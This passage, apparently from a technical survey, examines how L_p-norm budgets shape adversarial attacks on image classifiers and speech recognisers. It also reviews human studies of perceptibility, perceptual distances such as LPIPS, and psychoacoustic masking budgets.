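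The attack keeps pixels between 0 and 1 by replacing each one with ½(tanh(aᵢ) + 1) and searching over aᵢ. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, every aᵢ gives a valid pixel. Clipping inside the objective can leave the search stuck, because small changes to a pixel far beyond its limit don't affect the clipped image, so the gradient for that pixel is zero.

The L2 version produces the same kind of uneven noise as the L2 step. At the minimum, the gradients of the two terms cancel, except where a pixel has reached the edge of the box. The gradient of the squared L2 norm is 2δ, so the perturbation at all other pixels is proportional to the gradient of f.

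The same method fails for L-infinity. The norm measures only the largest change, so if one pixel has changed by 0.50 and another by 0.49, the penalty reduces the first and has no effect on the second. After the next step the second may be the larger, and the search alternates between them without progress. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change above a threshold, which they lower by 10% each time the attack brings all the changes below it. Their average L-infinity distance of 0.013 on CIFAR-10 was hardly better than the 0.014 from repeated gradient-sign steps with a search over ε.

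### Searching for the pixels to change

Under an L0 budget, the attacker must decide which coordinates to change and what values to give them. This would be easy if the loss were linear. With the gradient w from the table, the image (0.2, 0.9, 0.5, 0.6) and a budget of one pixel, the attacker would turn the second pixel black and raise the loss by 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. With a larger budget, they would rank the pixels by how much loss each could add and change the top ones.

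In a network, the effect of changing one pixel depends on which others change, and the changes are too large for the gradient at the original image to predict their effect. There are more than 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image. Finding the smallest set that works is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. The L0 count has no useful gradient either, because it stays the same when an already changed pixel is adjusted slightly and jumps by one when a new pixel changes.

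Zhong and colleagues show that a one-step L0 attack can change the wrong pixels. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on one-step L0 perturbations of 20 pixels. Its accuracy was 90.4% under that attack, higher than the 77.5% it reached on unaltered images, but 0.0% under a strong combination of L0 attacks. Scaling down the one-step perturbations did not expose this weakness, since accuracy never fell below 69.1%. The one-step perturbations also changed very different pixels from the strong ones, so the one-step attack failed mainly because of which pixels it changed rather than how much it changed them.

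The Jacobian-based saliency map attack, an early practical attack by Papernot and colleagues, avoids the full search by choosing greedily which pixels to change. In each round, it uses gradients to score every pair of pixels and picks the pair that most raises the target label's score while lowering the other labels' scores. Carlini and Wagner estimated that this takes 2³⁶ operations per round on ImageNet images, too many for them to run the attack.

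Their own L0 attack works in the opposite direction. It starts with every pixel free to change and runs the L2 attack, then finds the pixel that contributed least and holds it at its original value. It repeats this until the L2 attack fails. They estimate a pixel's contribution by multiplying its change by the gradient there. Choosing the pixel with the smallest change instead makes the final set of changeable pixels 1.5 times as large. On MNIST, with random targets, their attack changed 16 pixels on average, compared with 45 or 56 for two versions of the saliency attack.

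Attacks can work without gradients. Kotyan and Vargas extended their group's one-pixel attack to several pixels, describing each changed pixel with two numbers for its position and three for its colour. A one-pixel attack on a CIFAR-10 image therefore has 5 unknowns, compared with 3,072 for an L-infinity attack, and it cannot exceed its budget. An evolutionary algorithm searches for these numbers by keeping and varying the candidates that most reduce the model's confidence in the correct label. Out of 100 images, it fooled an undefended network on 24 with one pixel, 70 with three and 79 with ten. A different evolutionary algorithm fooled the network on only 12 with one pixel but 85 with ten, so neither set of figures reliably measures how many images are vulnerable.

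A more recent approach replaces the count with something that has a useful gradient. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, use

δ₁²/(δ₁² + σ) + … + δₙ²/(δₙ² + σ),

with σ = 0.001. A change of 0.5 adds 0.996 to this sum, almost a full count, while a change of 0.01 adds only 0.09. Because the sum is smooth, an attack can minimise it together with a term for failure, much as in the Carlini–Wagner method. On its own, however, the smooth count leads to tiny changes in every value, since tiny changes cost almost nothing. After each step, σ-zero therefore sets every change below a threshold to zero. The threshold rises while the image fools the model and falls when it does not.

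Cinà and colleagues tested σ-zero on the network that Croce and Hein had trained against L1 perturbations. It changed a median of 32 colour values, compared with 52 for the best of the fast earlier attacks. With a limit of 100 values, σ-zero succeeded on 98.5% of images, and a version of PGD with an L0 projection succeeded on 67.5%. On an undefended ImageNet classifier, σ-zero changed a median of five colour values. The closest rival needed seven and took almost 200 times as long per image. These medians include images that the classifier already gets wrong, which count as zero because they need no change, so the medians for correctly classified images would be higher.

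### What a budget favours and what it requires

A norm makes some perturbations more efficient than others, but it does not always rule out the less efficient ones. An L0 budget forbids changing all the pixels, and an L-infinity budget forbids a large change to any pixel. But an L-infinity budget still lets the attacker leave some pixels unchanged, although Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Lp-norm Distortion-Efficient Adversarial Attack*, write as if every pixel had to change. In the four-pixel example, leaving the last pixel unchanged lowers the rise in loss from 0.105 to 0.100.

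Zhou and colleagues show in the same work that L2 perturbations can be much sparser than attacks usually make them. They start from an L2 attack that uses only the model's predicted label, then test which changes they can undo while the model still misclassifies the input. On MNIST, this left 47% of the pixels unchanged, and the L2 distance was 8.1% smaller than that of competing attacks. Part of the original spread probably came from noise rather than from the norm, because an attacker who sees only labels has to estimate directions from random probes, and the noise in these estimates ends up in the perturbation.

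In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) ran the fullest test of whether L1 attacks need large changes to a few values. They kept the L1 budget but capped how far any single value could change. They ran three L1 attacks, including L1-APGD and SLIDE, on six pairs of dataset and ordinarily trained model, for 18 settings in total, with an L1 budget of 4 for small images and 20 for ImageNet. For each setting, they looked for the tightest cap, from a fixed list, at which the attack kept at least 95% of its uncapped success rate.

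The cap on the change to any single value was never looser than 32/255, and in two settings it was 2/255. At the chosen caps, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success, while their largest single change shrank by a median of 80%. In one of the clearest cases, a cap of 4/255 lowered the success rate of L1-APGD on an ImageNet classifier only from 89.0% to 85.0%. At that cap, an attacker must change at least 1,275 values to use the full L1 budget of 20, so the perturbation is spread well beyond a few dots.

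Shirian and colleagues selected the caps for keeping at least 95%, so the 97% is less impressive than it sounds. The main finding is that such tight caps met that condition. The comparison also depends on the strength of the uncapped attack. Against a vision transformer on ImageNet, L1-APGD succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap, 78.8% with a cap of 32/255 and 67.3% with the selected cap of 4/255. Any perturbation that respects a cap is also allowed without one, so the best possible uncapped attack must succeed on at least 78.8% of images. The selected cap therefore kept at most 85% of the achievable uncapped rate, rather than the published 106%. Shirian and colleagues attribute such reversals to limited search. On a different ImageNet model, a similar gap fell from four points to two when they ran the attack five times instead of once.

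An attack must account for the cap while it searches. In the four-pixel example, the L1 step changes the second pixel by −0.4. Clipping this change to a cap of 0.2 afterwards halves the rise in loss, from 0.28 to 0.14, and leaves half the budget unused. Using the other half on the third pixel brings the rise to 0.18. Shirian and colleagues compared searching within the cap with clipping afterwards, on a CIFAR-10 model with a cap of 16/255. L1-APGD succeeded on about 92% of images when it searched within the cap and on 47% when its finished perturbations were clipped. For a minimum-norm attack, the figures were 92% and 4%. Clipping probably reduces the minimum-norm attack's success more because that attack looks for perturbations that only just change the label, so almost any reduction undoes them.

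The cap lowered the largest change even when the L1 totals were equal. Shirian and colleagues reran L1-APGD without a cap on the same images, giving it exactly the L1 total that each capped perturbation had used. On the CIFAR-10 model, the median largest change was 0.31 without the cap and 0.06 with it. Both kinds of perturbation fooled the model on nearly all of these images, so L1 attacks on ordinary networks tend to make large changes to a few pixels but do not need to.

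Results were mixed for adversarially trained models, which learn from perturbed images. On the network that Croce and Hein trained against L1 perturbations, L1-APGD still met the 95% condition with a cap of 32/255, although it succeeded on fewer than 9% of images with or without the cap. A model trained against several norms needed a looser cap of 64/255. On two models trained against L-infinity perturbations, L1-APGD met the condition only without a cap. This may be because a tight cap limits the attacker to small changes of the kind these models have learned to resist. However, SLIDE kept all its success on one of the two, an ImageNet model, at a cap of 4/255. Without a cap, SLIDE succeeded on only 6.0% of images, compared with 20.8% for L1-APGD, so it may have found only the images that were easiest to attack.

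## What image budgets say about what people see

Researchers choose budgets partly so that people won't notice the change and partly so that the correct label stays the same. Both aims depend on what people see, but researchers adopted the usual image budgets with very little evidence from people.

### Where the customary budgets came from

Mądry and colleagues set two of the three customary L-infinity budgets in 2017, when they trained and tested networks at 0.3 on MNIST and at 8 steps out of 255 on CIFAR-10. They took the L-infinity ball from Goodfellow and colleagues, who had used 0.25 on digits, and reported no test with people for either budget. The MNIST budget is about 77 steps out of 255, almost ten times the CIFAR-10 budget. A change that large turns the black background of a digit visibly grey, so 0.3 only makes sense as a claim that the digit's label stays the same.

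Mądry and colleagues pointed out that a budget stops making sense once an attacker may change every pixel by more than 0.5, because the attacker can then turn any image a uniform grey, which no classifier can label. Yet an earlier paper had reported 70% accuracy for its defence at a budget of 0.7. Mądry and colleagues also tested their MNIST network on L2 perturbations of size 4.5 and remarked that changes this large could confuse even a person.

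*Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes attempts to retrain the MNIST network with budgets from 0.1 to 1.0. Training failed above 0.3, which the paper calls understandable because distortion that large is "clearly perceptible". This explanation is weak because the distortion is already easy to see at 0.3, and a later model had a proven accuracy of 87% at 0.4.

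The origin of 4/255 for ImageNet is harder to trace. Mądry and colleagues worked only with MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the panda example used a budget of one 8-bit step, not four. Changes of four steps seem hard to see in most photographs, which may be reason enough for the choice, though this is only an impression.

Statements about visibility from these years mostly describe what the researchers intended. Carlini and Wagner say that the single-step attack uses an ε small enough "to be undetectable". *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (2018) gives 0.1 as a typical small value for imperceptible perturbations. A study with human participants that year tested 0.1 on CIFAR-10 images, and its results did not support calling the perturbations imperceptible.

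### Images that look alike but lie far apart

Two images can look alike even when the L_p distance between them is large. Take a picture of black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide. Shifting the pattern sideways by one pixel barely changes how it looks, but it turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. The L-infinity distance is 1, the largest possible. For an image of CIFAR-10 size, the L2 distance is 55.4, also the largest possible, so even a photograph of a bus would be closer to the original in L2 than the shifted stripes are.

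In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (2018), Sharif, Bauer and Reiter measured how far two CIFAR-10 images were from their originals after other researchers had slightly rotated and shifted them. People would still see a dog and a horse, but a classifier labelled them a cat and a truck. In each image, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 colour values had changed. The L-infinity distance was at least 0.87, and the L2 distance was at least 15.83, more than thirty times the customary budget of 0.5.

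A change of colour or brightness can also exceed the budgets, without moving anything in the image. Raising every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.05 makes the picture slightly lighter. If no value reaches its limit, the change measures 0.05 in L-infinity, 2.8 in L2 and 154 in L1, which exceeds all three usual budgets.

A viewer who flips between two such versions would notice the shift or the change in brightness, so these pairs are similar but not strictly indistinguishable. They still matter for a defence, because a model that resists every change within an L_p ball may fail on harmless changes outside it. Sharif and colleagues note that the best defences against L_p attacks at the time failed on rotated and shifted images.

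### Images within a budget that people read differently

Sharif and colleagues tested the opposite claim, that a small norm is sufficient for an image to look like the original. They ran separate online studies of L0, L2 and L-infinity with 399 people in the United States. Because images can be similar in many ways, they asked for labels rather than judgments of similarity. Different people saw different versions of the same images, and each person chose one of ten labels. If people disagree about the label, the versions cannot be perceptually the same.

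Each participant labelled 25 images, each shown at its original size and enlarged two and four times. One group saw unaltered images. A second saw adversarial examples that were not meant to mislead people. A third saw images about as far from the originals as the second group's, but altered to mislead both people and the classifiers. The classifiers were the robust networks of Mądry and colleagues.

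A member of the research team made the misleading digits by hand, editing 75 MNIST digits in a photo editor with feedback from the classifier and trying to change as few pixels as possible. The edits changed 4.5% of the pixels on average, or about 35 out of 784. The saliency map attack, which supplied the digits for the second group, changed 4.9%.

For the CIFAR-10 images, they used structural similarity (SSIM), a score of at most 1 that compares local patterns in two images. Their attacks favoured high SSIM for the second group and low SSIM for the third, within the same norm limit. The table gives the average share of labels that matched the original.

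| Measure | Images | Size of change | Unaltered | Not meant to mislead people | Meant to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | MNIST | 4.9% or 4.5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 | CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The L0 result is the clearest. People almost never gave the edited digits their original labels. They saw a different digit rather than a damaged version of the original, and their confidence was 4.19 on a five-point scale, nearly as high as that of people who saw unaltered digits. Confidence was only about 3 for the misleading CIFAR-10 images, compared with more than 4.3 for the unaltered ones, which suggests that many of the misleading images had become hard to recognise rather than clearly something else.

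At an L-infinity distance of 0.1, even the attack that tried to preserve the image's appearance significantly lowered people's accuracy, from 91% to 79%. At an L2 distance of 6, the drop from 93% to 89% was not statistically significant, and Sharif and colleagues concluded that 6 was a reasonable limit. They had chosen it by trial because they found no evidence in the literature for any upper bound. But people can notice a change and still label the image correctly, so the 89% does not show that they would miss the change.

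Both CIFAR-10 distances are well above the budgets usually used today. An L-infinity distance of 0.1 is more than three times 8/255, and an L2 distance of 6 is twelve times 0.5. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that smaller limits might make it impossible to mislead people. Their study refutes the general claim that closeness in a norm guarantees similarity, but it does not show that 8/255 is too large.

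### Invalid examples at 8/255

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained a network that kept 73.71% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the customary budget of 8/255, three points better than the previous best. They measured this under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. To examine the budget, they asked whether people could still label the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that the network got wrong.

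Three members of the team labelled the attacked images and rated their confidence as high or low. GPT-4, a language model that also accepts images, gave a fourth set of labels. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid. The invalid images made up 28% of the images that fooled the network and 7% of the whole test set.

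The invalid images fall into two groups. In 39% of them, most people chose the same wrong label as the network, and the attack had often changed the picture to show a recognisable object of that class. The rest were ambiguous because the attack had left no clear object of any class.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would reach 90.46% accuracy on the full attacked test set. They assume that people would correctly label all 7,371 images that the network got right, and add the average number that people got right among the other 2,629, which was about 1,675 (64%). People would surely miss a few of the 7,371, so the estimate is an upper bound. It also does not measure how well people withstand an attack, because the attack targeted the network, not people.

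The study is small, as its researchers acknowledge, and all three people who labeled the images worked on the project. CIFAR-10 images have only 32 by 32 pixels, so some are hard to identify even without a perturbation. The network's accuracy on unaltered images was 93.68%, which means it misclassified 632 of the 2,629 images before any attack. People did about 25% better on the unaltered versions of the 2,629 images than on the attacked ones, but they also mislabeled some of the unaltered versions. The rule for validity uses only labels for the attacked versions, so some of the 727 may have been doubtful before the attack. The drop of at least 21% for every person is better evidence that the perturbations themselves removed information.

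Larger images have the same problem. Bartoldson and colleagues report that Gaziv and colleagues (2023) misled people about high-resolution ImageNet photographs with L2 perturbations small enough that researchers often regard them as mostly unnoticeable. They also list Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) among the studies in which adversarial images misled people at higher resolutions or under other norms. Elsayed and colleagues (2018) had earlier attacked networks without robust training, and their images misled people only when people had little time to look.

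Gaziv and colleagues found that perturbations mislead people more easily when they are made to attack a robust network. This is probably because an ordinary network can be fooled through faint patterns that people don't use. Robust training removes many of these weaknesses, so the attacker also has to alter features that people rely on. The assumption that a budget preserves labels may therefore hold for an ordinary network and fail for a robust one at the same ε. For the same reason, early adversarial examples that looked harmless at some ε are poor evidence that the whole ball is harmless.

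### Models that ignore changes people notice

Training a model to give the same answer throughout an L_p ball is a mistake if the right answer changes inside the ball. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues made this argument in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* and tested it on MNIST. They reversed the usual attack, trying to change the label people give an image without changing the model's answer. In one example, changing only 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5, but overly robust models still classify it as a 3.

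For each digit, the attack searches the dataset for the closest digit of a different class, allowing small rotations and shifts that do not affect the label. It then moves the original towards that digit as far as the budget permits. Under L0, it also looks for a smaller set of pixels that is enough to change the digit. The researchers made 100 examples for each budget this way and edited others by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and an example succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

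The L0 attack succeeded on 55 of 100 digits, and its successful attacks changed about 26 pixels on average. Under an L-infinity budget of 0.3, the automatic attack succeeded on 21% of digits and hand editing on 26%. At 0.4, these rates rose to 37% and 88%. Even the customary MNIST budget of 0.3 therefore does not preserve labels, because an attacker can turn at least a fifth of the digits into different ones.

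Tramèr and colleagues then compared the models' answers with the new human labels. On the successful automatic examples at 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with people 33% of the time, while the L-infinity network of Mądry and colleagues never did. Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks with budgets from 0 to 0.4. Those with larger budgets resisted ordinary attacks better but agreed with people less on the reversed attack. Even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 agreed with people less on that attack than a network with no defence.

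The paper's most striking case is the model with a proof of at least 87% accuracy at a budget of 0.4. On all 100 automatically generated examples at that budget, including those that had failed to change people's minds, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time (the paper's introduction says 60%). On 50 examples edited by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is mathematically correct, but it covers accuracy on the test set's original labels, which no longer fit many of the altered digits.

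According to Tramèr and colleagues, a model can learn to ignore such changes and still do well on ordinary digits by relying on features that predict the label in the dataset but do not define it. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue to whether a digit is an 8, and noise of 0.4 barely affects this clue. MNIST contains too few unusual digits, such as thin 8s, to expose a model that relies on the count. Training on digits that had also been rotated and shifted brought the models' judgments closer to people's, though models with large budgets still did worse than an undefended network.

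MNIST is unusual because its customary budget is so large. Tramèr and colleagues chose it because no other image dataset had models that were robust over a large ball. Their examples from other datasets exceed the customary budgets. They replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple at an L2 distance of 19, almost ten times the usual 2, while random noise of the same size was imperceptible. They also cite a cat that looks like a printed shower curtain after a change of 16/255. The 727 invalid images suggest that part of the problem also occurs at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, but nobody has shown a loss of agreement with people there as large as the one on MNIST.

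### Distances computed by a network

The obvious remedy is to use a distance that agrees better with human vision. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) start from an ideal distance, d\*, that would measure how different two images look to people. Their perceptual threat model permits every change for which d\* stays below the threshold of visibility, which may differ from image to image. No one can compute d\*, so they replace it with LPIPS, a distance introduced by other researchers in 2018 that compares the internal activations of a neural network.

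LPIPS works in three steps:

1. Pass both images through an image classifier and record the activations at each layer. Every position in a layer has a list of activations, one per channel.
2. Scale each list to an L2 norm of 1, then divide the whole layer by √(w × h), where w and h are its width and height. This keeps layers with many positions from dominating.
3. Join all layers into one long vector φ(x) and take the Euclidean distance, d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂.

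LPIPS is still an L2 distance, but between activations rather than pixels. The original version also weights the activations according to human judgements of similarity. Laidlaw and colleagues leave out these weights because the unweighted version already matches human judgements well. They tested this by asking online participants to judge seven kinds of adversarial perturbation at several strengths. For all seven, LPIPS correlated well with what the participants noticed.

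They attack a model under this budget by maximising

L(x′, y) − λ·max(0, d(x, x′) − ε),

where λ sets the penalty for exceeding the budget, much as in the Carlini–Wagner attack. On ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet, this attack reduced the most robust classifier they studied to 2.4% accuracy. They then trained a classifier on perturbations from a faster version of the attack and tested it against five other kinds of perturbation: L-infinity, L2, small spatial distortions, recolouring and changes to JPEG compression. An image counted as correct only if the classifier withstood all five.

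By that standard, the classifier reached 32.5% accuracy, compared with 12.3% for a classifier trained on L2 perturbations and 0.5% for one trained on L-infinity perturbations. The 32.5% is still low, but the classifier had no training on any of the five attacks. Robustness within an L-infinity ball gave almost no protection against harmless-looking changes outside the ball, which is the weakness the striped image illustrates.

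The main objection to LPIPS is that it measures distance with a neural network, and adversarial examples can fool neural networks. Goodfellow and colleagues, quoted by Sharif and colleagues, anticipated this problem. They found adversarial examples disappointing partly because computer vision often uses Euclidean distance between network features to approximate perceptual distance. An attacker could look for an image that is plainly different from the original but produces similar activations, and its LPIPS distance would be small. LPIPS may also overstate how visible adversarial noise is, because the noise changes a network's activations a lot while people barely see it.

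A distance that correlates with human judgements on seven known kinds of perturbation can still make either error, because an attacker searches for cases where the correlation fails. Laidlaw and colleagues compute the distance with either the attacked model itself or a separate network. Using a separate network avoids giving the distance the same weaknesses as the attacked model, though the separate network has weaknesses of its own.

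Tramèr and colleagues prove a more general limit. A distance is aligned with human labels if, for every image, all images with the same label are closer to it than any image with a different label. Anyone who had such a distance and at least one labeled example of each class could label any new image correctly by copying the label of the nearest example. Building an aligned distance is therefore as hard as building a perfect classifier, which would not need the distance to defend it. LPIPS can be a better approximation than a pixel norm, but we shouldn't expect it to be exact.

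Simpler perceptual scores such as SSIM can misjudge similarity. Sharif and colleagues found an SSIM of only 0.36 between the horse and its slightly rotated and shifted copy. In another test, SSIM rated a picture of an animal as more similar to a picture of a different animal (0.89) than to a noisy copy of itself (0.77). Combining scores does not necessarily help. If a budget permits any image that passes at least one of two tests, it permits every different-looking image that either test lets through.

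### The case for keeping norms

Norms avoid these difficulties because they do not model perception. Anyone can compute the L-infinity distance between two image files and get the same number. An LPIPS value depends on the network, its weights and the layers used, so the same ε may permit different changes in two papers. A proof of robustness also needs an exact description of the permitted set. Norms make such proofs possible, as with the model with the proven 87%, though the proofs establish less than one might hope.

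A norm's ball is also much easier to search thoroughly than the set of images LPIPS permits. Projected gradient descent can compute each L-infinity step and projection exactly. For LPIPS, the steepest step depends on how every activation responds to every pixel, and Laidlaw and colleagues can only approximate it in reasonable time. The permitted set is not convex, so they approximate the projection as well. When a model survives an attack, we therefore have more reason to suspect a weak search if the attack used LPIPS than if it used L-infinity.

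Tramèr and colleagues take their results to suggest that pursuing robustness to L_p attacks may be futile as a way to make models robust to adversarial examples in general. Carlini and colleagues, by contrast, treat an L_p test as a minimum that a secure model should pass. The two positions are partly compatible, because a test can expose weak models without being a good target for training. But the MNIST results show that passing at a larger ε is not always better, so a minimum test has to use an ε small enough that the perturbed images keep their true labels.

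A reasonable compromise is to use a norm as the attacker's limit and measure visibility separately. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, did this for images perturbed within an L-infinity budget of 8/255. They used four vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, and three sets of questions, and reported how much of the budget the stored images used for each of the twelve combinations. The largest change was always exactly 8/255, and the average was just below it.

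They also compared the perturbations with two harmless operations. One was saving the image as a JPEG file at quality 95, and the other was cropping two pixels and resizing the result:

| Change to the image | Mean LPIPS (lower is more similar) | Mean SSIM (higher is more similar) |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG at quality 95 | 0.006 | 0.967 |
| Perturbation within 8/255 | 0.067 | 0.892 |
| Two-pixel crop and resize | 0.074 | 0.696 |

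By LPIPS, the perturbation is about as large as the crop and eleven times as large as the JPEG change. By SSIM, its size is much closer to that of the JPEG change, probably because SSIM penalises small shifts heavily, as it did with the horse. A reader who saw only one score or one comparison could think the change either trivial or considerable.

LPIPS also varied widely between images. The mean for the twelve combinations ranged from 0.051 to 0.080, but the largest value for a single image was 0.385, more than five times that of the average crop. Khanmohammadi and colleagues therefore call the perturbation small but "make no claim of invisibility", and add that a minority of the altered images look different on close inspection. They do not say how large that minority is, and it can't be determined from LPIPS or SSIM without a test on people.

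## What audio budgets say about what people hear

Researchers can measure a change to a recording with the same L_p norms they use for images, but whether people hear the change depends largely on the sounds around it. A hiss that nobody notices under speech is obvious in the pause between two sentences, even if the samples change by the same amount. Many audio researchers therefore measure the perturbation relative to the original sound, and some use a model of hearing to find where the original sound would mask it.

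### Amplitude, decibels and signal-to-noise ratio

Sound is a rapid rise and fall in air pressure, and the amplitude of a sound is the size of these swings. In a recording, the largest sample gives the peak amplitude. The usual measure of overall level is the root mean square (RMS),

rms(x) = √((x₁² + … + xₙ²)/n) = ‖x‖₂/√n,

where n is the number of samples.

People can hear sounds over a very wide range of amplitudes, so engineers compare levels on a logarithmic scale, in decibels (dB). If two sounds have powers P₁ and P₂, the first is 10·log₁₀(P₁/P₂) decibels above the second. Power is proportional to the square of amplitude, so a difference of 20 dB means a hundred times the power, or ten times the amplitude, and doubling the amplitude adds about 6 dB. A decibel figure compares two levels, so it means little without the reference level.

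The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the original sound with the perturbation:

SNR = 10·log₁₀(‖x‖₂²/‖δ‖₂²) = 20·log₁₀(rms(x)/rms(δ)).

A higher SNR means a weaker perturbation. At 0 dB the perturbation is as strong as the original.

If an attack with an L-infinity budget of 0.01 moves every sample up or down by exactly 0.01, the perturbation has an RMS level of 0.01. The SNR is then 20 dB against speech with an RMS level of 0.1, but 0 dB against a quiet passage with an RMS level of 0.01. A perturbation with the same L-infinity budget can therefore be faint in one part of a recording and easy to hear in another.

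A single SNR for the whole clip can conceal this difference. If the loud and quiet passages each take up half the clip, the overall SNR is 17 dB, even though the SNR in the quiet half is 0 dB. An SNR budget also lets the attacker concentrate the perturbation. In a clip of steady speech, an attacker with a 20 dB budget can leave 99% of the clip unchanged and add a burst as strong as the speech to the remaining 1%.

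The L2 norm also grows with the length of the clip, as it does with the size of an image. At 16,000 samples a second, the perturbation of ±0.01 has an L2 norm of 1.26 over one second, 2.83 over five seconds and 5.66 over twenty, although its amplitude is the same throughout. An L2 budget of 2.83 would let an attacker change every sample of a one-second clip by 0.022, but every sample of a twenty-second clip by only 0.005. SNR corrects for length because the original's L2 norm grows too. An SNR of at least 20 dB limits the perturbation's L2 norm to one tenth of the original's, so the radius of the L2 ball differs from clip to clip.

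### A budget relative to the loudest sample

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, attacked DeepSpeech, a neural network that transcribes speech. They tried to make it output a phrase they chose, since an untargeted attack may cause only a spelling mistake. They took 100 clips from Common Voice, a public collection of recorded speech, and randomly chose ten wrong transcriptions as targets for each. They counted an attack as successful only if the output matched the target exactly.

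They measured the perturbation in decibels, but by its peak instead of its power:

dB_x(δ) = 20·log₁₀(‖δ‖_∞/‖x‖_∞).

The relative peak is the L-infinity norm of the perturbation relative to that of the clip, in decibels. It is negative when the perturbation is quieter than the original, so −40 dB is a smaller distortion than −30 dB. The measure adjusts for how loud a recording is, but a single loud sample sets the limit for the whole clip, including quiet passages. Reversing its sign does not give the SNR. If the speech in the example above peaks at 0.5, the perturbation of ±0.01 has a relative peak of −34 dB but an SNR of 20 dB.

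The attack succeeded for every clip and target, with a mean distortion of −31 dB. Carlini and Wagner compare this to the difference between the background noise in a quiet room and a person talking. Ninety-five percent of the distortions were between −15 and −45 dB, or about 18% and 0.6% of the clip's peak. Their abstract describes the altered audio as over 99.9% similar to the original, probably because they treated 30 dB as a power ratio of 1,000 to 1. In amplitude, a distortion of −30 dB is about 3% of the peak.

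The distortion also depended on the task:

| What the attack makes DeepSpeech do | Mean distortion | As a share of the clip's peak |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribe speech as a chosen phrase | −31 dB | 2.8% |
| The same, with an improved loss | −38 dB | 1.3% |
| Transcribe classical music as a chosen phrase | −20 dB | 10% |
| Output 50 characters for each second of audio | −18 dB | 13% |
| Transcribe speech as silence | below −45 dB | under 0.6% |

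DeepSpeech can output at most 50 characters a second, and each extra character in a target phrase made the perturbation about 0.1 dB louder. The improved loss guarantees success only when the recogniser picks the most likely character at each moment. If it compares several candidate transcriptions, as DeepSpeech can, the output is often close to the target but not exact.

Carlini and Wagner had to raise the distortion by about 10 dB for these small perturbations to survive added noise, and by about 15 dB (more than five times the amplitude) for them to survive MP3 compression. None of the perturbations worked when played through a loudspeaker and re-recorded with a microphone.

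Carlini and Wagner acknowledged that their measure might be imperfect but argued that people would not hear a small enough perturbation. They invited readers to listen to the recordings but did not run a listening test, so it remained unclear whether −31 dB was small enough.

### How a loud sound hides a quiet one

A loud sound can mask quieter sounds at nearby frequencies, making them inaudible. MP3 compression uses a model of hearing to discard the parts of a recording that masking hides. An attacker can use the same model to add sound where an MP3 encoder would remove it.

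Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, built a budget from masking in four steps:

1. Short-time Fourier transform. Cut the recording into overlapping windows of 2,048 samples, or 0.128 seconds, and compute how much of each frequency every window contains.
2. Power spectrum. Convert these amounts to decibels and shift the scale so that the loudest component is at 96 dB.
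3. Masking threshold. Find the maskers, which are peaks in the spectrum that are audible in silence and stronger than anything close to them in frequency. Each masker raises the level that other sounds must reach to be heard, most of all near its own frequency. Combine these effects with the threshold in quiet, the faintest level people can hear in silence, to get a threshold θ(k) for each frequency k.
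4. Loss. Compute the perturbation's power spectrum p(k) on the same scale, and penalise only the parts above the threshold:

(1/K) × the sum over k of max(p(k) − θ(k), 0),

where K is the number of frequencies, here 1,025.

Suppose a window had only four frequencies, with thresholds of 60, 45, 30 and 20 dB, and the perturbation measured 55, 48, 10 and 22 dB. It exceeds the threshold by 3 dB at the second frequency and by 2 dB at the fourth, so the loss is 5/4, or 1.25. The third frequency is 20 dB below its threshold, but this does not offset either excess. The strongest part of the perturbation, at 55 dB, adds nothing to the loss because a louder sound covers it.

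The perturbations that stay below every threshold form a set like an L-infinity ball, except that each frequency in each window has its own limit, which depends on the original sound. This set is convex, unlike the set of images within an LPIPS budget, so it should be easier to search.

Qin and colleagues add the masking loss to the usual loss for missing the target phrase, and adjust the weight between the two as the attack runs. They found it hard to satisfy the masking thresholds from the start, so their attack first looks for a small perturbation under an L-infinity budget, then drops that budget and tries to push the perturbation below the thresholds. Parts of the final perturbation may still exceed the thresholds, because the masking loss penalizes this but doesn't prevent it.

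The thresholds are also only estimates. A sound file does not specify how loudly someone will play it, so placing the loudest component at 96 dB is an assumption. A listener who turns up the volume may hear sounds below the model's threshold in quiet.

### What listeners noticed

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018) had already used the hearing thresholds of MP3 compression to attack Kaldi, a speech recogniser that combines a neural network with an older statistical model. They let the perturbation exceed the thresholds by up to a set margin, which ranged from 0 to 50 dB. Success rates ranged from 91%, for music with no margin, to 98%, for speech with a margin of 40 dB, which allows a hundred times the threshold amplitude. The attack does not have to use the whole margin, and on average it exceeded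 the thresholds by far less than 40 dB.

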